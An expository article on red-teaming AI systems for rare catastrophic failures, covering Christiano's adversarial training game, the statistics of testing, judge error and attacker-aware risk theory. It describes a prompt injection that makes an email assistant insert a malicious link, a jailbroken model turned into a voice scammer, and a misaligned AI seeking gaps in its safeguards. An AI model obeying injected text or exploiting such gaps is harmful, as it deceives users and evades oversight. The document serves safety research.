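# Red teaming for rare catastrophic failures of AI systems, and planning for adversaries who seek them out

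## Catastrophic failures, red teams and adversaries

Red teaming means assigning people or programs to find situations in which a system fails, so that its developers can act before those failures occur in use. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model or a product built around one, and the red team tries to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Red teaming matters most for systems that rarely fail, because ordinary use reveals few of their failures, and some may be too harmful to discover that way.

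### Failures, safeguards and attacks

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *learning with catastrophes*, defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people would not let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A catastrophic failure is one so harmful or irreversible that a single occurrence outweighs a long record of good service, such as ten years of careful driving.

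A failure regime is a set of situations in which a system that otherwise works well fails, often for one shared reason, though the failures may look scattered. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case that Microsoft's AI red team found in a model that accepts both text and pictures. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, so someone who tested it only with those would have been reassured, but it often complied when the instructions were inside a picture. The team traced all these failures to too little safety training.

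Those refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any training, filter or monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In another Microsoft test, the red team jailbroke a language model to act on a fraudster's aims, then connected it to speech software to create an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

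In a jailbreak the attacker types the prompt, whereas in prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that the system acts for the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a concealed instruction, and the assistant follows it and puts a malicious link in the summary. The user does nothing unusual and the scammer never has access to the assistant. The attack works because language models often have trouble distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing.

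The scammer is an adversary, a party who wants the system to fail or do harm and acts to cause it. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. For the email assistant, the attacker might be a fraudster who can send messages, has little money and wants bank details. The same assistant would need different tests if the attacker were a foreign intelligence service. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a template with slots for the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness and the eventual harm. The actor need not be hostile, because the Microsoft team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

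### Christiano's proposal: search, judge, train, repeat

Most red teams report the failures they find and leave others to fix them. Christiano's 2016 proposal combines finding and fixing by training the system on the failures the red team finds.

The proposal concerns a learning agent, A, that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, τ, of what the agent observed and did, and a reward, r, between 0 and 1. During training, the developers can show any transcript to a judge, who decides whether it is catastrophic. There is no judge in operation, because nobody has time to review each action before the agent takes it. The judge should mark a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. A training method is evaluated by the probability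 that the agent produces even one catastrophic transcript in real use, and by the total reward it earns if it produces none.

Each of the two conditions on the judge prevents a different problem. Without the plausibility condition, a red team could win by feeding the car camera and radar signals that no street could produce, and the training wouldn't prepare the car for anything it would encounter. The requirement of a bad decision addresses a problem raised by a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of Christiano's post. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, then some environment produces the catastrophe whatever the agent does, and no amount of training helps.

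With unlimited use of the judge, we could solve the problem by running A in every possible environment. Whenever a transcript was catastrophic, we would add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and start again. For a competent learner this process provably ends, because the number of corrections cannot much exceed the number the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free way of acting. But trying every environment is impractical. Just thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion possible situations, and each additional feature doubles that number.

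Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, B, which is the red team. Before each real episode the two play a game:

1. B plays the part of the environment, A responds as it would in earnest, and together they produce a transcript.
2. If the judge finds the transcript catastrophic, it goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1. The count of games starts again from zero.
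3. If the transcript is harmless, B receives −1 and the two play again.
4. Once B has failed to win N games in a row, where N is a number the developers choose, A goes on to the real episode.

Red teaming depends on the inference that if B cannot produce a catastrophe, the real world will not produce one either. This holds only if B is better than nature at producing problem inputs, where "nature" means whatever the system will meet in use. B need not be perfect, because it can safely miss situations that would never arise during the system's working life.

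The game gives B two advantages over nature. First, B is rewarded for causing catastrophes, while natural situations arise regardless of whether A can handle them. Second, B's attempts do no damage. The judge can evaluate hypothetical transcripts, so B can stage many disasters before A acts in the real world, whereas natural failures occur only in real episodes. Even so, Christiano wrote that the approach has serious problems and probably cannot work on its own.

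The judge is a weak point too. A person can recognise a car crash, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human reviewer. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

DeepMind (2022) built a similar loop for much milder harms, such as offensive replies and leaked data. One language model wrote test questions, a second answered them, and an automatic scorer picked out the harmful answers. Developers could then use those answers to train the second model not to give them. DeepMind suggested that researchers could later use the same approach to look for failures they had so far only hypothesised.

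### Red teams and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Government evaluators treat benchmarking as separate from red teaming. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, covers benchmarking in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) but excludes adversarial testing. The guide warns that benchmarks can become less useful through saturation, when the leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them, or contamination, when a model has trained on the test's contents and scores better than it would on unseen questions.

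Even a brand-new benchmark can miss rare catastrophic failures, because its items are written before anyone has watched this particular system go wrong. It exposes a failure regime only if one of its items happens to fall inside that regime. If a strange answer suggests a weakness, a red team can aim its next hundred attempts there. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms people have already thought of, while a model with new abilities may bring harms that nobody has yet written a question about. They developed their automated scammer through this kind of exploration, after noticing how persuasive newer models might be.

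Red team results are hard to compare, which leaves benchmarks with a large advantage, since two models that take the same test get comparable scores. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some testers had thirty minutes and others had two weeks. Some instructions simply told testers to make the AI misbehave, while others named one risk area and supplied a taxonomy of it.

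The same researchers then tested how much the wording of the attacker's instructions matters. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, wrote 45 versions of the instructions, and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the risk either very broadly or very precisely than when the description fell in between. They also tended to succeed more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. These were simulations with AI attackers, so the effects may differ in size for human teams. Still, a report that a red team found little is hard to interpret without knowing what the team was told to look for.

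Developers combine red teaming with repeatable tests and use the results of one to inform the other. When Microsoft prepared its Bing chatbot, more than 50 of its specialists attacked the product in weekly rounds, according to Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an industry body. Microsoft then used the failures they found to build larger test sets that it could run repeatedly. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends repeating the red teaming as well, since an update to a system can introduce new weaknesses or undo earlier fixes. In a pilot evaluation, the US standards agency NIST (2025) combined model testing and red teaming with field testing, in which people use the system in realistic settings.

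Neither method can show that a system is free of catastrophic failures. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. Christiano's stopping rule has the same limit. When B loses N games in a row, the agent may be safe or B may be a poor adversary, and the developers cannot tell which from the count alone.

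### From war games to chatbots

Some of the confusion about what red teams can do comes from the term "red team", which has changed meaning twice. It began in military war games, where in the United States a blue team fought a red team that played the enemy. Computer security then adopted it for exercises in which skilled hackers copy an attacker's methods and try to break into a particular system or network. CSET notes that in computer security the task is well defined and the practice is mature.

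The term "red teaming" has a looser meaning in AI. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in the field knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise held up to then. The term now covers everything from hunting for security holes to auditing a model for discrimination, according to *Organization Matters* (2025). It also covers work that is closer to measuring ability. In 2023, for instance, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn how far its model could help someone who wanted to cause biological harm. The company taught the experts how to jailbreak the model, so the findings concern the model's knowledge more than whether its safeguards would stop a determined stranger from extracting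 it.

Security teams cover more stages of an attack than AI red teams do, but a systematic review cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) found no paper in which a security team had exploited an AI component. AI red teams tend to test a model in isolation and miss the databases, filters and other software around it. This is a problem for systems like the email assistant, where the weakness lies in the model but the damage depends on what the model can read and whom it can contact.

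Unlike military and security red teams, which stand in for an enemy, Christiano's B stands in for the world. B only has to be better at making the agent fail than the world is, and the world is not particularly set up to make it fail.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Computer security has had names for these two situations since the 1990s: Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, and Satan's computer, which goes wrong by malice. The second name comes from *Programming Satan's Computer*, in which the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which machines identify users and authorise payments. A protocol may involve only two to five messages, but it is hard to get right because an opponent may control the network that carries them. Anderson and Needham compared designing for such a network to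 programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security writer Schneier (2001) explained that a program for Murphy's computer must survive random errors, while one for Satan's computer must survive an intelligent adversary who repeatedly arranges the worst failure at the worst time.

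One example is a British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its central computer was busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but didn't link it to the account number, which was also on the card. A criminal with the right equipment changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He taught others to do the same. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal centrally.

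On Murphy's computer this flaw hardly matters. A card would almost never end up with one customer's PIN and another customer's account number by accident, and the bank could have counted errors in ordinary use for decades without discovering the problem. Once one person went looking, thieves caused the failure as often as they wanted, without breaking the encryption.

Expert review did not reliably catch such flaws. Anderson and Needham mention one published protocol whose fatal error went unnoticed for twelve years and another, which Needham had helped to design, whose flaw went unnoticed for seventeen. "It is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil", they concluded, and a red team has to attempt the same thing. Red teaming a language model is probably harder still, because a protocol is a few lines long and has a precise goal, and neither is true of a language model. An adversary also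 does not have to be brilliant. Surveys of banks and utility meters found that most real security failures came from opportunists who exploited plain blunders in design and management.

Suppose a red team has worked on a system for months, and one failure regime remains that ordinary use would reach once in a thousand years. The developers can probably accept that risk if the failure would only happen by chance. But the thousand-year estimate is little reassurance if the system has a dedicated adversary, meaning a capable one who wants to disrupt this particular system and keeps trying after setbacks. The two questions are therefore how well red teams can find rare catastrophic failures before a system goes into use, and whether the people who plan for AI risks must assume that someone else will look for the failures that remain.

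## Statistics: how much testing a rare failure takes

The simplest way to look for failures is random testing, which means running the system on situations drawn from ordinary use and counting how often it fails. A red team is worthwhile only if it does better. Random testing works well when failures are common, but when they are rare it needs more tests than anyone could run. A few lines of algebra give the approximate failure rate at which this happens.

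### The rule of three

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that the system fails on one situation drawn from a stated distribution, such as last month's real requests. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose all n do pass. Many values of p could have produced that result, but under the larger ones it would have been a surprising piece of luck. If we rule out every value that gave a clean run less than a 5% chance, the largest value left satisfies

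(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n.

The rule is familiar in medicine, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the first discussion of the rule to 1975. Drug companies use it to estimate how high the risk of a side effect could be when nobody in a trial suffered it. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as 1 in 500.

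The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many clean tests a developer needs to rule out a given failure probability. The last column below assumes a billion uses a day, which is realistic since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts daily queries to language models in the billions.

| Upper bound on the failure probability | Clean tests needed | Failures per day still possible at a billion uses |
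|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. A test run with no failures cannot show whether it is. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to one fixed prompt and saw nothing harmful, so their lower bound on the harm rate was zero. When they made the model's choice of words more random, four harmful answers appeared. They then developed a method that searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true rate.

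Failure probabilities near 1 in 100 million occur in ordinary settings such as driving. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Any deaths would lengthen the test. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years.

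### What a clean result proves

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a developer deciding whether to release a system also wants to know how much a clean result should change their mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio for this, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of one half halves them.

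The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the unsafe system fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, the unsafe system passes all 520 with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.594, and the acceptable one with probability 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 0.771. A perfect score is therefore 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe system as from the acceptable one. Someone who started out 50% sure that the system was unsafe would still be about 44% sure after seeing a perfect score.

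Kaur got this result mainly because the unsafe system passes the test more often than not, and less because the two chosen rates are so close together. Even if the unsafe system were compared with one that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common failures. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.073, and a clean run cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. In general, cutting the odds by a factor k takes about ln k / (p(1 − r)) clean tests, where p is the unsafe rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it. With r at one half, Kaur's exact figures are:

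| Effect of a clean run on the odds that the system is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cuts them tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many tests. Getting stronger evidence about the same rate takes far fewer extra tests, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of k. Kaur ties the required evidence to the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start even, a run of tests without a failure has to cut those odds a hundredfold. If releasing it is a million times as bad, the number of tests only triples. Testing for catastrophic failures therefore takes so many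 tests mainly because the failures are rare, and much less because they are so harmful.

Kaur divides failures into two groups based on how many tests a developer can run. With a budget of 100,000 tests, the dividing line is an unsafe rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures more common than this, a run with no failures can at least halve the odds, and at the 1% level a modest public benchmark reduces them much further. For rarer failures, no passive benchmark within the budget can halve the odds, however varied its prompts, so Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

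The assumed budget is probably low for automated tests. Angell and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, which is more than three million answers per model. Three million independent tests would lower the boundary to about 1 in 2 million, but these answers are not independent tests because they repeat the same 313 requests. Many catastrophic failures could also be rarer than 1 in 2 million.

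Finding one failure can also be weaker evidence about the failure rate than it seems. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favours 0.5%, since a system with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the same result favours the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.54. For a catastrophic failure, though, developers often need to know whether the system is capable of it before they need to know the rate, and one reproducible failure establishes that it is.

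Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, which takes even more tests because both models' results are uncertain. Kaur calculated that if the true failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, running 520 prompts on each model has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance takes about 3,679 prompts per model. For studies of how much AI adds to a person's ability to cause harm, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least a 95% chance of detecting a real difference, because it considers missing a danger worse than raising a false alarm. A study that finds no significant difference may just have been too small, so the paper also recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences outside limits the researchers set in advance.

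### Why a red team can beat a benchmark

Because a red team searches for failures, its campaign might have a 90% chance of finding one that occurs only once in a million uses.

Kaur's formula applies here with different inputs. Let q₁ be the chance that one red-team campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if the system is acceptable. A campaign can succeed against an acceptable system because the team may elicit something trivial that the scoring counts as harm. When a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

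Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. The ratio is then 0.1/0.9, so one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold. Kaur counts evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds, so this result is worth 3.17 bits. If unsafe systems fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000, a passive benchmark needs around 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. Three independent campaigns that all found nothing would cut the odds 729-fold.

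If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign yields no evidence. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns together yield 2.92 bits, less than a single failed campaign from the more discriminating team. All these teams have the same 90% attack success rate against unsafe systems, so that rate alone is a poor measure of how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

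Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. If one study allows a single attempt per prompt and another keeps the best of many, the second will report a higher rate even if its attack is no better. The rate also depends on the choice of harmful requests and judge.

The 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real red team. To measure q₁, a developer needs to test how often the red team finds the failure in a positive control, a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the developers already know to be acceptable. A team that reliably finds a known flaw may also not be good at finding one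 that nobody has imagined, so its clean result is strong evidence only about failures that resemble the control.

Testers can also easily count too many trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. Under Christiano's stopping rule, if the same adversary B plays every game, its N losses in a row may provide little more evidence than one loss.

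### When the assumptions fail

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security firm, and such firms stand to gain from the view that skilled testing beats benchmarks. No scholarly reply to the paper seems to have appeared yet. But the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check, though the inputs are more doubtful.

The number of independent tests is uncertain because benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The usual rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 520 prompts provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

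Users can also repeat a request, so a test that samples one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that could produce harmful answers. When Angell and colleagues took only the top answer from one of Meta's Llama models, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of their 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also estimated such rates with far fewer samples by using importance sampling, which tests mostly where failures are likely and then reweights the results.

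With an AI agent, a failed attempt may bring the next one closer to success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test of a four-step task, part of an evaluation of whether Google's Gemini models could spread by themselves. The testers had started the agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed all forty runs. At 97.5% confidence, such an agent could make 185 attempts in use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1% if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. Both figures rest on the untested assumption that an agent starting from a prepared state is at least as likely to succeed as one that got there by itself.

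The test prompts may also differ from what people will type. A test with no failures bounds the failure probability only for the distribution its prompts came from, so a system could still fail often on requests that are common in use but almost absent from the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the queries came from ordinary use, and a benchmark of hostile prompts might still resemble real attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would allow a check.

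Testing reveals a failure only if somebody notices it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that reports no harm how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. In AI tests, the judge is often another language model. If it catches a fraction s of the failures, the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge misses a quarter of all failures at random, the bound rises by a third, which a developer could accept. But the paper also found attacks that made some judges pass every harmful answer as safe. With such a judge, even a million clean tests put no bound on the failure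 probability.

Judges raise false alarms as well. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs from attacks on language models, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these outputs. Nobody labelled the outputs that the first judge had passed, so the study provides little evidence about missed failures. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with a stricter cut-off, but their 74% may still be too high, because a single false alarm among 10,000 answers is enough to count a request as harmful.

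Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they know its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this: people and the judge label the same calibration examples, and researchers use the judge's error rates on those examples to adjust its score on the full test. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the corrected figures can become unstable when the calibration set is small. If a catastrophic failure has never happened, there may be no genuine examples of it to include in the calibration set.

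A very long run of tests without a failure can itself be a reason for suspicion. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a piece of software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but has some doubt that the tests are independent. The assessor wants to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. At first, each test without a failure raises the minimum confidence in this claim that the assessor can justify. Eventually further tests without a failure lower it, because such a long run could also mean that the tests are too easy or that the scoring misses failures.

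The decline does not occur if the software might be completely free of faults. That is plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but nobody could reasonably claim it of a language model. In some of Salako and Zhao's cases, an assessor who has seen a few failures can justify more confidence than one who has seen none. Developers can get some of that reassurance without waiting for accidents by planting known failures among the tests and checking whether the scoring catches them.

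## Risk theory: what changes when an opponent chooses the situation

The rule of three bounds a system's failure rate on situations like those in the test, but an adversary can choose other situations. Most of the theory about this difference comes from terrorism research, where a government has to divide a budget among targets that either a storm or an attacker might hit.

### Average case and worst case

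Let f(x) be the chance that a system fails in situation x. The failure probability in ordinary use is the average of f(x), weighted by how often each situation occurs. An adversary who knew f perfectly and could bring about any situation in a set S would choose the worst one, so the failure probability would be the maximum of f over S. A failure regime that covers one situation in a trillion hardly changes the average, but it can raise the maximum from nearly 0 to 1.

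Computer scientists make the same distinction for algorithms. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, needs roughly 30 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order, but a simple version needs about 500 billion for the worst possible order. Programmers usually accept this because the worst orders are extremely rare among random ones. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that average performance is much less reassuring for highly capable AI, partly because a system with goals that conflict with human values would itself look for situations that its safeguards don't cover. Unlike the case for worrying about human attackers, this argument assumes that the system is misaligned.

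The risk from a real attacker falls between the average and the maximum, because the attacker first has to find a bad situation. Suppose a system handles 10,000 inputs a day, and one input in a million triggers a catastrophic failure whenever anyone enters it. Ordinary users then cause a failure about once every 100 days. An attacker who sends random inputs of the same kind needs a million attempts on average to find a trigger. After that, the attacker can cause another failure in one attempt by reusing the trigger, while ordinary users still cause failures at the same rate as before.

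An attacker who searches 3,000 times more efficiently, a gain researchers have measured in simulation, needs only 333 attempts on average, or a single attempt if they already know the trigger.

| Who supplies the inputs | Average inputs until the first failure | Average inputs until 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Attacker searching blindly | 1 million | About 1 million |
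| Attacker searching 3,000 times more efficiently | 333 | About 1,300 |
| Attacker who knows the trigger | 1 | 1,000 |

At 10,000 inputs a day, ordinary users would take 274 years to cause a thousand failures. The last column holds only if nobody fixes the flaw first, which is unlikely, but even one catastrophic failure is too many. Rate limits help mainly against blind search. If an attacker can send only 100 inputs a day, a blind search takes 27 years on average, while the efficient search takes just over three days.

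Three million clean tests would rule out a failure probability above one in a million, but the system could still have a flaw that the efficient attacker, sending 10,000 inputs a day, would find in under an hour.

### Many copies at once

Developers often run many copies of one model, and the copies share its flaws. Suppose there are 100,000 copies, each copy handles one input a day, and one input in a million still triggers the failure. If the inputs are independent, the whole group has about one failure every ten days. Two or more copies fail on the same day about once in seven months, and ten or more about once in 100 trillion years. An attacker who knows the trigger and can send it to every copy makes all 100,000 fail at once, which is as many failures as would occur by chance in about 2,700 years.

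Simultaneous failures can do far more harm than the same number spread over time. If the copies drive cars, emergency services can handle one crash every ten days but not 100,000 in an afternoon. Scattered failures also give the developer time to fix the remaining copies after the first accident.

The calculation exaggerates the contrast because chance failures are not always independent. A faulty update or a loss of satellite navigation could affect every copy at once. An attacker also needs a way to reach all the copies, which is easier if the copies read the same website or data feed than if each responds only to its own user.

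### An attacker who can do research

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of events by their consequences. Engineers developed it for accidents such as those in nuclear reactors, and the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a version for terrorism:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence if it does

Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that this formula can lead a defender to protect the wrong target, because the attacker may learn something before acting.

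In their example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks: A, which has a 30% chance of success, or B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. A standard assessment predicts that the attacker will choose B, since it is twice as likely to work, and recommends spending the whole budget on defending against B.

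Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 it is no, and the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are:

- Defending only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Splitting the defence: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting saves 36,000 more lives, although attack B is still more likely. The research also raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

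The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know. If the attacker's research could only move the estimate for B to 80% or 40%, and the estimate for A to 35% or 25%, the attacker would choose B whatever the research found, and the defender should protect B rather than split.

For such cases Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, called an uncertainty set, and chooses the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases. Their figures imply the following expected deaths:

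| Defence | Attacker can research neither attack | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both, and prefers A if both would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting has the best worst case, with 144,000 expected deaths compared with 342,000 for defending only B. But it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker has learned nothing. Robust optimisation also relies on judgement, because somebody has to decide which possibilities to include in the set, and far-fetched ones can dominate the result.

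An attacker who can research both options does nothing in the 28% of cases where neither attack would work, and succeeds in the other 72%. An attacker who has to guess succeeds in 60% of cases. Brown and Cox suggest that the attacker who can do research may be less of a threat because they sometimes do nothing, but that is true only of the number of attacks.

With AI systems, an attacker can often do this research easily. Anyone can try inputs on a public chatbot before using one in an attack, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can study it in private. If the target runs the same model with the same safeguards, finding that an input works on a test copy is much like learning in advance that B will succeed.

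### Estimates that change the risk

In the example above, the attacker never sees the defender's estimates. If the attacker does see them, they can affect which attack the attacker chooses. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the third. Brown and Cox call such a ranking self-defeating, because an attack will not happen if the experts rank it most likely.

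Another attacker doesn't know which attack would work and carries out whichever one the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would be just as accurate. The same estimates can be wrong for one attacker and right for the other, because the true risk depends on how the attacker uses the estimates.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on patience. If an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, someone who attacks on a random day succeeds half the time. Someone who waits for a day when the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. Raising the threshold to 99% increases the success rate to 99.5% and the average wait to 100 days. The defender therefore can't give the formula's "probability that it succeeds" a definite value without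 knowing how long the attacker will wait. Because each update changes an AI system, a patient attacker may have many favorable days to choose from.

Data on past attacks can also lead defenders to strengthen the wrong defences. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, which seems to favour strengthening the defences against A. However, elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers most of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded with 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and ordinary attackers with 5% and 10%. If stronger defences against A push both groups to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. Jailbreak data could mislead defenders in the same way if experts had tried one method and beginners another.

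In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) found that in her model a defender does at least as well by announcing defences as by keeping them secret. Visible defences can deter an attack or steer it towards a less damaging target. Bier lists exceptions, such as air marshals, who cannot be on every flight and so protect more flights if nobody knows which ones they are on. Computer security specialists also use decoy machines that seem to hold valuable data, which work only if the attacker cannot recognise them.

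### Concentrating or spreading the defence

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, studied how to divide a limited budget between sites when each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. Against random threats, the defender should concentrate on the priority sites where spending has the most effect. Against an attacker, the defender should spread the budget to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither matches the common practice of dividing the budget in proportion.

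An invented example shows why. An unprotected hit would do 100 units of damage at site X and 80 at site Y. The defender has ten units of budget, each of which lowers the damage by 5 at X or by 4 at Y. If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, the defender should spend the whole budget at X. This lowers the damage there to 50 and the average over the two sites to 65. But an attacker would then hit Y and do 80 units of damage.

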